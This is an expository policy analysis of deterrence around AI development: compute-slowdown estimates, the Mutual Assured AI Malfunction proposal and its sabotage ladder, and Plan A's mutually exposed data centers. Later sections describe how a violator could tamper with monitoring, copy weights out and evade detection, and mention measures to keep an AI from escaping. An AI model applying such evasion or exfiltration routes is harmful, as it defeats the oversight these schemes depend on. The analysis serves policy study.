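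### How much slower is progress with a tenth of the compute?

A second, narrower 2026 study estimates that AI would improve about six times more slowly if a company had a tenth of the compute for research and development, with an 80 percent confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. The study compares two companies whose compute stops growing at the same point in development, one with its full amount and the other with a tenth. The cut applies equally to experiments, automated researchers and training.

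Earlier models, including the AI Futures Model, multiply all the training compute a company has ever used by its current software efficiency. This causes trouble when compute suddenly falls. If the modeller cuts the total by nine-tenths, the company's best model gets worse overnight, even though it still has the weights. If the modeller leaves the total alone, each new algorithm improves training runs that finished years ago. The second study avoids both errors by counting only new computation at the current efficiency. Let E be effective compute, T the rate at which the company spends compute on training, and S its software efficiency. Then E grows by T × S per year, and its proportional growth rate is

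r = TS / E

When compute falls to a tenth, r also falls to a tenth at once. It then partly recovers, because E is growing more slowly while better software keeps raising S. How far it recovers depends on two things: the factor m by which research slows when it has less compute, and a number β that measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The long-run slowdown is

N = (m × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

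If β is close to zero, ideas stay easy to find and N is about m. If β is very large, software hardly improves and N approaches 10. With the invented values m = 4 and β = 1, N is about 6.3. N is larger than m because the company with less compute needs better software to reach any given level of capability, so by then it has fewer easy ideas left, which adds to the direct slowdown m.

With the other settings held at their medians, the slowdown stayed between 5.2 and about 6 across different levels of capability. When compute was cut two years before AI could automate coding, the median slowdown was about 5. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. The real slowdown may be somewhat larger, because in the model no company ever has to restart training from scratch, which would take very long with a tenth of the compute.

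A slowdown factor gives a delay once one knows how much work is left:

delay = (N − 1) × time remaining at full compute

With N = 6, a project one year from superintelligence is delayed by five years, and a project two months away by ten months. The strike study estimates a delay of at most three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence. At the bottom of the second study's range, where N is 3.5, the one-year project is delayed by two and a half years, which is within that limit. At the top of the range, it is delayed by seven years. Both studies use the AI Futures Project's work on software progress, so their broad agreement that later attacks cause shorter delays is not independent confirmation.

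Keeping compute low delays AI more than a single large loss does. In one run of the AI Futures Model, stopping all growth in compute at the start of 2027 delayed the automation of coding from 2030 to 2039, even though no chips were destroyed. An attacker could achieve a similar effect only by suppressing construction for years.

### What a year is worth

For a company, a year's delay is expensive but bearable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its roughly $10 billion value over its lifetime. Such a site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so the cost may look surprisingly low. The delay mostly pushes the revenue into the future instead of eliminating it. (The estimate covers a late opening, and an owner whose building was bombed would also have to replace the building and the chips.)

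A government in a race cannot treat lost time this way. If the delay is longer than its lead, it falls behind, and an extra year of operation at the end of the data center's life won't restore its lead. A delay that costs a company a twentieth of an investment could eliminate a government's entire advantage.

### The United States and China

An attack would be much harder for China than for the United States. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times China's compute, which gives it a lead of one to two years. China would therefore have to destroy many more sites, with armed forces less able to operate far from home. China also relies on Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled, so destroying the factories that supply the United States would damage China's own AI program. The strike study rates a Chinese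 first strike as almost infeasible and predicts that American retaliation would leave China further behind than before.

An American attack would have fewer targets to hit, but China is a nuclear power, and the war would be extremely hard to contain. The imbalance fits RAND's finding that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

### What the delays mean for striking first

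These estimates give the owner of a vulnerable data center little reason to attack first. The owner can recover much of the loss by pooling its surviving compute and rebuilding, neither of which requires a war. A strike would also delay the owner less as it gets closer to its goal. An exposed missile, by contrast, remains just as easy to destroy throughout a crisis.

A smaller possible loss reduces the pressure to strike first but does not remove it. The adapted version of Ellsberg's rule gives the probability of enemy attack above which striking first is the better choice. If war itself counts as a loss of 100 and a first strike saves nine-tenths of the compute at risk, reducing the possible compute loss from 1,000 to 100 raises that threshold from 0.18 to 0.55. A government that was sure of an attack, and could prevent nearly all of it, would still do better to strike first. But it could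 rarely expect to prevent that much against a major power with many ways to attack.

The owner could also wait and then retaliate in kind. Waiting a week makes almost no difference, but waiting a year could matter a great deal if the rival is close to superintelligence, because by then the same strike would delay the rival much less.

The attacker faces a similar deadline. A strike that might have delayed a rival by seven years early on may delay it by only six months near the end, so a government that wants to stop a rival's program has a reason to act before its chance disappears. Its weapons are safe in their silos and hangars, but using them later would have less effect. This gives it a motive for preventive attack even when nobody's data centers are about to be hit.

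## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: the proposal to leave AI projects open to sabotage

A government that fears a rival's AI program could attack it without warning, or it could announce in advance that it will sabotage any attempt to build a superintelligence alone and hope that the rival never tries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an arrangement of the second kind and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The name echoes *mutual assured destruction* (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

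Wohlstetter wanted to protect American bombers so that nobody would be tempted to attack them. MAIM, by contrast, relies on AI projects staying exposed to sabotage. Whether this would keep the peace depends largely on whether exposure makes a project's owner cautious or makes the owner hurry to finish before an attack comes.

### Why rivals would want to stop the project

If only one state had superhuman AI scientists and engineers, it might develop new weapons faster than others could respond. Better missile defenses or cyberweapons could undermine nuclear deterrence. Rivals could not rely on a promise that the state would use its AI peacefully, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to intervene before the project succeeds.

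The project they fear most is an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research that could set off an intelligence explosion. In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a country only months ahead could use a recursion to leave its rivals far behind.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, doubt that such a gap will open. They point out that AI progress has been fairly steady and that a country that falls behind can steal the leader's model weights. A supporter of MAIM acknowledged in the comments that states would have less reason for sabotage if they were confident that the gap would stay small. The supporter also counted theft of weights as a mild form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap.

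### The ladder from espionage to missiles

MAIM includes a range of possible attacks, which Hendrycks and colleagues arrange as an escalation ladder:

1. Spies find out what the rival's AI project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil its training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centers.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

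Starting with milder methods gives the rival a chance to back down before anyone fires a missile, and it shows the attacker whether those methods are enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the owner of a large AI project could not protect it against all this. Burying a data center would make construction take three to five times as long, or six to ten years if an ordinary large site takes 24 months, as the Carnegie Endowment estimates for the United States. An underground site would also cost far more, leaving less money for chips, and hackers and disloyal staff could still reach it. A rival could also sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that any company that stopped to fix it would fall behind its competitors.

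The proposal also includes measures to keep a crisis from getting out of hand:

- Governments would discuss which AI projects they consider threatening and how they would respond to them.
- Owners would build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- States would avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage. The model here is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses.
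- Inspections, perhaps with help from AI, would show each side what the other was doing.

Discouraging hardening is the most unusual of these. Under MAIM, a purely defensive step can look like preparation to seek dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardens its project and dismisses demands for transparency and negotiation, other states will have ample confirmation of its "belligerent intentions". RAND researchers have since proposed nearly the opposite, a strategy to make AI research more resilient (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*).

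### Does a data center resemble a city or a missile silo?

Wohlstetter and Schelling warned that exposed weapons tempt an attacker. But a government whose own cities are exposed has a strong reason not to start a war, because the other side could destroy them in retaliation. Stability therefore depended on both vulnerable cities and safe weapons. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped keep the cities exposed, while both superpowers went on hardening their missile silos and hiding their submarines.

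MAIM can have a similar effect only if a data center resembles a city. In some ways it does, because its owner cannot fire it as a weapon and would retaliate mostly with forces kept elsewhere. The supporter who replied to Wildeford and Delaney saw no general reason why sabotaging a rival's AI project would stop the rival from sabotaging yours.

This could change as AI takes over more hacking and cyberdefense. If a state's best hackers were AI agents running in its largest data center, an attack on the building would also weaken its ability to retaliate. The data center would then be more like a missile silo, and its owner might have a reason to use the agents before losing them.

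An attacker also has more to gain in safety from destroying a data center than from destroying a city. Killing a city's people does not make the attacker safer, which is one reason a city can be held hostage for decades without being harmed. Destroying an AI project removes the thing the attacker fears, so the attacker may want to strike even if the owner has done nothing except continue its work.

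For this reason, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that MAD kept the peace because both sides had secure retaliatory forces, so neither could gain from a first strike. MAIM would instead make the constant threat of a first strike a policy.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works differently from MAD because it depends on preemption rather than retaliation, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Strictly speaking, what they describe is closer to prevention. They think comparisons with MAD are mostly unhelpful and that MAIM should be judged on its own merits.

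That answer deals with several objections, but it also gives up the most reassuring part of the nuclear analogy. If MAIM is a policy of preventing dangerous projects by force, the long nuclear peace is little evidence that it would be stable. Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with Iran is not encouraging either, because the wider war with Iran began five months after they made it. But Iran is a poor test of *mutual* vulnerability, because it could not attack American nuclear facilities as the United States attacked Iranian ones.

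Nuclear powers also protect their cities by threatening devastating retaliation. If the same threat protected their data centers, rivals would not dare to attack them and MAIM would collapse. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could take this approach by committing itself to massive retaliation, hardening its data centers and concealing its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clearly agreed rules. The supporter of MAIM called the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and thought it a plausible but destabilizing option.

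MAIM works only if a data center is as exposed and harmless as a city but much safer to attack. Building data centers in remote places makes them safer to attack because fewer people would die, but the Cold War precedent for this was placing silos and command posts away from cities. Fewer deaths would make a threat to strike more believable and might make retaliation milder, but they would also make an actual strike more tempting.

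### Racing to finish before the attack

An AI project might produce a system that can defend it, whereas a city remains exposed to nuclear attack however hard its inhabitants work. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND critique of the MAIM proposal, appeared in March 2025, a week after the proposal. Mazarr later restated one of its main points, that a state able to reach superintelligence before anyone attacks its project can then prevent the attack. The state may therefore respond to the threat of sabotage by speeding up.

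Rehman and colleagues also argued that a state has little to lose by continuing its AI program, because if a rival sabotages the program, the state loses only what it would have given up by stopping.

A simple calculation shows when this objection holds. Let V be the value to the owner of finishing, H the value of halting, and K any further cost that sabotage brings beyond the loss of the program. Let q be the chance of finishing before the sabotage succeeds. Racing is worth qV − (1 − q)K on average, so the owner does better to race when

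q > (H + K) / (V + K)

The values below are invented.

| Situation | V | H | K | Race if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting loses everything, and sabotage costs nothing more | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sabotage also brings some punishment | 100 | 0 | 25 | 0.20 |
| The rival halts too, so halting is tolerable | 100 | 50 | 25 | 0.60 |
| As in the third row, but the prize is enormous | 10,000 | 50 | 25 | Less than 0.01 |

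The top row is the case Rehman and colleagues describe, where any chance of success is worth taking. MAIM can avoid this case in two ways. One is to add punishment by threatening targets outside the AI program. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that this would replace fairly stable deterrence with a more dangerous kind. Threatening to make a project fail (*deterrence by denial*) tends to cause less escalation than threatening to hurt the country behind it (*deterrence by punishment*).

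The other way is to make halting more attractive, which has the larger effect with these numbers. A state that halts while its rival continues may expect to end up under the rival's control. MAIM gives it some protection, because it can still sabotage the rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race to AGI without this protection, in which a player who waits does nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If each state can stop the other, waiting is no longer pointless, and an agreement to slow down together becomes more appealing.

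The bottom row shows an objection known as the "Jackpot Jinx". If the prize for reaching superintelligence is large enough, even a tiny chance of winning it seems worth the risk of being sabotaged. One version allows the prize to be infinite, in which case no finite punishment could deter anyone. But an infinite prize would justify starting a nuclear war as readily as racing to superintelligence, so this version proves too much. The objection is more convincing if the prize is very large but finite, though real leaders may not simply multiply prizes by probabilities. The MIRI essay notes that a cautious government might avoid a project that would probably fail, even if the average outcome looked good, but that fear or ambition could make leaders accept risks they would normally refuse.

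The chance q depends mostly on timing. Suppose a rival needs three months to discover an intelligence recursion, decide what to do and carry out the sabotage. A project that needs six more weeks will probably finish first, but one that needs two more years probably won't, so its owner has reason to be careful. Abecassis thinks a recursion could be too fast for rivals to identify and stop, while Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months to years. If they are right, exposure to sabotage should restrain an owner for most of the project, but less so in the last few weeks, when the owner could probably finish before a rival acted.

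If the owner hurried, it would also alarm the rival, which might then act on weaker evidence. Knowing this, the owner would have still more reason to hurry. Schelling found this kind of spiral in warning systems. Rehman and colleagues feared it would lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Governments would still spy on each other, misread what they saw and consider sabotage. They think MAIM at least gives governments warnings, a range of responses that starts with mild ones, and a reason to accept inspections. They also argue that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to race. The rival would have to spend time and money on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose less risky methods if sabotage threatened only the most dangerous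 ones.

MAIM's proponents are right that rivals would have a motive for sabotage in any case. But their argument that protection slows a rival down relies on the rival hardening its facilities, which they elsewhere treat as evidence of hostility. A state that responds to MAIM by hardening its facilities would lose some speed and give its enemies a reason to attack before the work is finished.

### Would a government carry out the threat?

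A threat of sabotage deters only if the other side expects the sabotage to happen and to work. Wildeford and Delaney list features of nuclear deterrence that MAIM lacks or may lack. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, its source is clear, the victim can be confident that its forces will survive and its retaliation will succeed, and everyone understands the rules. Sabotage, by contrast, may fail, and governments do not yet agree that training a powerful AI could be a reason for war. It is also unclear how far a rival's project must go before sabotage is justified, and the project's progress is hard to observe, which makes the problem worse (AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, 2025).

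Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not require the victim to know who attacked it, because a training run that is likely to fail is not worth starting, whoever would be responsible. This is a good answer for secret sabotage, but it is less useful for bargaining, since a government that wants its rival to stop has to let the rival know that more attacks will follow.

The attacks most likely to work are the ones a government would be most afraid to use. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. (The simulation of strikes on compute used only several dozen sites, but that would still be a large attack.) According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, China has a particular problem because the United States seemingly has no way to tell that an incoming strike by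 Chinese long-range missiles is not nuclear. Even a cyberattack could be dangerous because, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one.

Secret sabotage is much more credible. Intelligence agencies and military hackers prepare for it anyway, as Hendrycks and Khoja observe, so it does not require leaders to believe in superintelligence. But it may achieve too little. Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian centrifuges before its discovery in 2010, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached, according to the MIRI essay. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis watched, players acting as the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides slowed down but neither stopped. He admits that the sample is limited, and players may be more willing to continue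 than a real government would be.

Secret sabotage may also get harder. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects human saboteurs to become less effective as AI systems do more of the work and check it for errors. If hackers and insiders could no longer do enough damage, missile strikes would be the only option left to states. *Against racing to AGI*, which is otherwise sympathetic to MAIM, calls that situation dangerously unstable.

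Mowshowitz also argues that North Korea built its bomb because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it. A government considering a bid for superintelligence could make the same assumption, and would be seriously mistaken if its rival was prepared to carry out its threat.

### Delaney's estimates

Delaney tried to put numbers on the argument, using the case of an American project and Chinese sabotage. He estimated three probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

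- There is a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. This means that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power.
- If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months.
- If it does, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war.

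Multiplying the estimates gives about 25 percent. Delaney describes the steps as largely independent, but the multiplication does not require independence, because each estimate already takes the earlier steps into account. The same estimates give the chances of the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
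| China expects it, but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

The 17 percent is the most worrying figure, though it is not an estimate of the chance of war, because the United States could refuse to back down and continue its work underground or across many smaller sites. But on these numbers, if China carries out effective sabotage, there is a 40 percent chance that it will not get the settlement it wanted.

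The estimates leave out the case in which MAIM works best, where fear of sabotage keeps the United States from ever starting a dangerous project. China would then have no need to attack, and Delaney's second step would not occur. The estimates also do not measure whether exposure to sabotage would make the United States rush its project, or how long any peace would last. Delaney treats the stability of the arrangement as a separate question and thinks it depends on whether each side can verify what the other is doing.

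These are one researcher's judgements, and other people's estimates are very different. One commenter on the essay gave 90, 95 and 70 percent, or about 60 percent together, for a version limited to mild sabotage, but put the chance of direct strikes at only 20 percent, which would bring the total down to about 13 percent. Another thought 70 percent was too high for the first step, because China's leaders would always find it easy to believe that their own companies were close behind.

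The reader who gave the higher numbers expected a few years of persistent, low-level sabotage while both countries continued to make progress. That arrangement would end once training took few enough resources to hide or defenses became too good to break, because MAIM depends on projects being exposed to sabotage. The reader expected a fast and probably secret race to follow.

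## Plan A: placing each country's compute within its rival's reach

MAIM relies on weaknesses that AI projects already have, whereas Plan A would create such weaknesses on purpose, by treaty. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a future in which the United States and China follow this plan and agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project offers the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Each country would build its new data centers where the other could destroy them, an arrangement called *Mutually Assured Compute Destruction* (MACD).

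Plan A has prompted the strongest argument that data centers could bring back the old pressure to strike first. Compute normally takes too long to be useful in a crisis. Under Plan A, though, the world would eventually have so much compute that an intelligence explosion might take only days. A government that expected to lose its data centers might then run them at full speed while it still could.

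### What the two countries would agree to

The deal would begin with an inventory of AI chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten) that the two governments could track down about 98.5 percent of existing chips. They would move those chips, and all new ones, into licensed data centers that the other country's inspectors could audit.

From about 2030, the governments would hold back software progress while letting compute grow. Companies could still study new algorithms, but they would have to publish them, and a consortium of governments would decide which ones were too dangerous to use. AI systems would improve mainly through added compute until they matched the best human experts in the mid-2030s. They would stay at that level while researchers worked out how to make a superintelligence safe.

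The compute that both countries build during the deal creates a danger if the deal collapses. Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, gave an example in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Two countries that were a year away from superintelligence when they signed the deal in 2029 might be only a month away if it collapsed in 2033, because they would have built so many more chips. MACD is meant to undo this by having each side destroy the compute that the other had built since the deal began, which would return both to roughly where they started.

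Kokotajlo suggests two ways to put each country's compute within its rival's reach. One is to design new chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a coded "continue" message from the rival country. Either country could then shut down the other's new chips by withholding the message. The other way is to put new American data centers in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival's troops could seize them. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would wreck the chips to prevent their capture, so the compute would be lost either way. He would use both methods because someone might hack the chips.

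The location should also limit deaths from an attack. If China had to fire missiles at data centers in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, the attack could easily start a world war.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls MACD a version of MAIM. Under MACD, unlike MAIM, both sides would agree beforehand and would build the means of destruction into the chips and the choice of data center locations. Critics doubt that other countries would cooperate. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of sovereign states, and adds that vulnerability does not necessarily produce stability. Kokotajlo is open to using other countries and thinks some would volunteer in return for money or influence over AI.

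### How more compute shortens an intelligence explosion

Tom Davidson makes the fullest case against MACD in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026). He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire outside its gates, then builds large wooden structures inside to study the fire. If the fire gets in, it will spread much faster than it would have without them. The wooden structures represent the compute that the two countries accumulate while they hold back software.

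In the plan's forecast, compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. Three years at the higher rate add 2.1 orders of magnitude, or roughly 100-fold. One more year at that rate and six at about 0.2 add another 1.9, also roughly 100-fold.

The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. After n tenfold increases, its length is therefore

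new length = original length / 5ⁿ

| Year the deal breaks down | Compute compared with 2030 | n | Speedup | Length, if it would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 2 | 25 | About 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 4 | 625 | About 14 hours |

Kokotajlo's estimate of a month in 2033 is twice as long as Davidson's. By the same rule, it corresponds to a 35-fold increase in compute, which fits Kokotajlo's rough figure of one or two tenfold increases.

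The algorithms banned by the consortium would add to the danger, because a company or government that broke the deal could immediately adopt all the ones that companies had published. The number of potential cheaters would also rise during the 2030s, as more companies and countries acquired enough compute for a fast intelligence explosion.

Chips that the inspectors failed to find are a smaller worry. Under the fivefold rule, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take about 19 years with 1.5 percent of the compute. This fits Alexander's report that a hidden project would need more than a decade. The owner of a hidden project also has no reason to hurry, because a rival cannot threaten chips it cannot find. The pressure to strike first applies to the large, visible data centers.

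### When running a data center resembles firing a missile

A half-finished training run in an ordinary data center cannot protect its owner during a crisis the way a missile might. But a data center that could produce a superintelligence in 14 hours might meet all four conditions for pressure to strike first.

The timing comes down to a comparison. Exposed compute begins to resemble a weapon when

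time to a decisive result < time to detect the violation + time to decide + time to destroy the compute

By Davidson's figures, the other side would have about 15 days to do all three in 2033 and a little over half a day in 2040. If the other side took longer, the violator could have a superintelligence and perhaps a decisive strategic advantage. It could then prevent its rival from building one, so being first would protect it, as destroying enemy missiles protects a nuclear power. Davidson writes that a government that fears another project will do this is "tempted to do it first to avoid being crushed". This is the reciprocal fear of surprise attack that Schelling described, except that each side fears an AI run instead of a bomber raid.

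One difference is that missiles do not turn on the country that fires them, whereas a government that rushes to build a superintelligence could lose control of it. Ellsberg's rule can take this into account. Suppose that losing control of the AI, or falling under the power of a rival that has superintelligence, costs a government 100. Losing its new data centers costs C. A safe and successful intelligence explosion is worth no more than a deal that holds, which counts as zero. Let s be the chance that the other side stops a forbidden intelligence explosion in time, and r the chance that a government that completes one loses control of the AI. Starting first becomes the better choice when the probability that the rival will start one exceeds

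p* = [sC + 100(1 − s)r] / [sC + 100(1 − s)]

The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | s | r | C | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACD nearly always works | 0.9 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.80 |
| MACD works half the time | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.36 |
| MACD is always too slow | 0 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.10 |
| MACD is always too slow, but governments expect to lose control | 0 | 0.9 | 40 | 0.90 |

If MACD were certain to work, the threshold would be 1 and neither side would gain by going first. If it were always too slow, the threshold would equal r, so a government that saw a 10% chance of losing control would break the deal as soon as it thought its rival was more than 10% likely to break it. Only fear of the AI itself would then deter the two sides from breaking the deal. Davidson points out that this fear may not last, because presidents change and public support for a pause may fade.

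### Copying the weights out first

A government that breaks the deal can keep part of what it gains even if its rival destroys the data centers. In a scenario Davidson describes, the government would first compromise the inspection equipment and start the intelligence explosion in secret. As the AI improved, the government would keep copying the latest weights and algorithms to a safe place. When the rival reacted by destroying the data centers, the violator would lose its compute but still have a much better AI than anyone else, giving it a head start in the race to rebuild.

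If these copies halve the loss from being caught in the first row of the table, from 40 to 20, the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.41, even though MACD still works nine times out of ten. The owner of a data center could run it for a few days and keep the results, whereas the owner of a missile either launches it or loses it.

Plan A includes some protection against copying. Alexander writes that the data centers' network connections would be so slow that sending the weights out would take decades, and that guards would search people for storage drives. These measures are meant to stop an AI from escaping. They would also hinder a government, but a government can bring soldiers and engineers, and it might overpower the guards once it no longer cared about secrecy. New algorithms would be harder to contain than weights, because a short description may be enough to reproduce them and researchers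 could memorize it. The protections would probably reduce what a violator could save, but not to nothing.

### How fast would it have to be?

The case for a return of use-it-or-lose-it pressure depends on several assumptions about speed, including that software alone can drive an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from empirical evidence that it could, because AI systems that improve AI research might more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If they are wrong, and progress stalls without ever more chips, a sudden run would achieve much less. But Davidson thinks Plan A could do the most harm in this case, because the extra compute might make a fast intelligence explosion possible in a world that was not going to have one.

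A second assumption is the starting figure of one year. The AI Futures Project's earlier *Takeoff Forecast* covers intelligence explosions lasting from months to years, so one year is a reasonable example but far from certain. The fivefold rule is also uncertain, and Davidson extends it across a 10,000-fold increase in compute, far beyond anything researchers could have checked.

More compute also cannot speed up some steps. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives the example of a test that takes a week to return a result, however many chips are available. To fit a year of work into a day, a project would have to find a way around nearly every such delay on its first attempt. The table shows how much these assumptions matter. Its last two rows assume that extra compute cannot shorten part of the original year.

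| Assumption | Length in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's figures | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Each tenfold increase in compute gives a speedup of 3.5 instead of 5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| The explosion would originally have taken three years | 44 days | 42 hours |
| Extra compute cannot shorten 1 percent of the year | 18 days | 4 days |
| Extra compute cannot shorten 10 percent of the year | 50 days | 37 days |

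(The speedup of 3.5 is the low end of the range in the study of how much more slowly a company progresses with a tenth of the compute.)

Unavoidable delays make the largest difference. If a tenth of the work has to take its normal time, an intelligence explosion lasts at least five weeks, however much compute anyone builds. That is long enough for a government to notice a violation, argue about it and act. The commenter's objection therefore weakens the 2040 figure a great deal and the 2033 figure much less.

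Finally, the superintelligence has to produce a decisive advantage quickly. If it exists only in a data center in Mongolia, it still has to defeat a nuclear power, and as Fearon argues, most weapons need engineering, production and training. Cyberattacks are faster. Production might also be faster in the world of Plan A, which would have billions of robots and automated factories by 2040. But if turning a superintelligence into military power took months, the other side could still destroy the data centers and threaten nuclear retaliation, and most of the pressure to go first would disappear.

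### Would the other side notice in time?

Kokotajlo relies on openness to make detection fast. In Plan A, companies would publish real-time records of what their research data centers were doing, so that rival companies, foreign governments and the public could check. He prefers this to monthly visits by auditors, because a company could misbehave as soon as the auditors left, and a few auditors might mistake dangerous work for harmless safety research.

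Davidson doubts that such a system would hold up against a government determined to cheat. The government might tamper with the monitoring equipment or set millions of expert-level AI systems to search for weaknesses. He proposes that all AI systems have safeguards that prevent such searches, but admits that people trying to strengthen the monitoring would need to study the same weaknesses.

Even if the records were perfect, the two countries could disagree about what they meant. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique, points out that radar can detect a missile launch, and that each nuclear power knows the other can detect one. Identifying a dangerous AI project might instead depend on the judgment of experts, who often disagree. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI systems that keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators think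 the work is acceptable, but American regulators think it should stop, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until both countries ban it. That dispute ends well, but it concerns research at an early stage. If an intelligence explosion had already begun, it might be over before the two countries settled a similar dispute.

One of the plan's authors replied in a comment on the critique that the group had debated how much structure to give the negotiations and would welcome a better procedure. He thought openness and MACD would be a large improvement even without one.

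### Would it destroy the data centers?

Destroying the compute could take too long as well. In Davidson's account, a violator might secretly disable the shutdown controls in its chips and fly in troops to defend its data centers. To prevent this, he suggests keeping each country's armed forces far from its own data centers abroad.

A third AI power would complicate Plan A. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers would have to be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could not destroy all of Europe's compute alone and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe might instead start an intelligence explosion together.

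Davidson worries most that governments would choose not to act. The United States does not launch a nuclear attack on Russia because Russia would retaliate. If the same reasoning applied to MACD, China would not destroy American data centers even if the United States broke the deal, because the United States would destroy China's in return. Fear of retaliation would then protect the country that broke the deal.

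Chip factories and robots could quickly replace destroyed compute, so Davidson argues that the victim of a violation would have to destroy them as well as data centers. In practice, this would mean destroying most of the physical economy on both sides. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and most people depend on a government payment that rises with the production of compute. A president who carried out MACD would cut off nearly every voter's income.

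Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the high cost of destroying the data centers is deliberate, because governments would threaten to do it over tariffs if it were cheap. They should do it only to stop something even worse, such as a rival's bid for world domination or an AI that might escape control. If other countries decline to destroy the data centers, they presumably think the danger is fairly low, and the world will still have gained several years to study it.

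This is a fair answer if governments judge the danger correctly and have time to think. It does not help much if they are wrong, and Kokotajlo says his main concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous. It also does not address Davidson's point about delay. A government could become frightened enough to act after a week of discussion and still be too late.

Davidson suggests letting very reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval if they detect a violation. This would make the threat believable, but it would bring back the risk of false alarms that worried critics of silo-based missiles. A false alarm could wreck two economies, and if the system had a one in ten thousand chance of one each day, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 31 percent.

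### The chips in cold storage

Some chips would survive MACD. Each country would keep some compute in "cold storage", out of the other's reach, so neither would have to use it quickly for fear of losing it. Countries would hold this compute in the same proportions as before the deal, which fits the aim of returning to the starting point.

Cold storage would, however, change the balance between the two countries. Davidson gives the shares that the plan assumes for 2040.

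| Compute | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to MACD | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| In cold storage | 80% | 8% | 12% |

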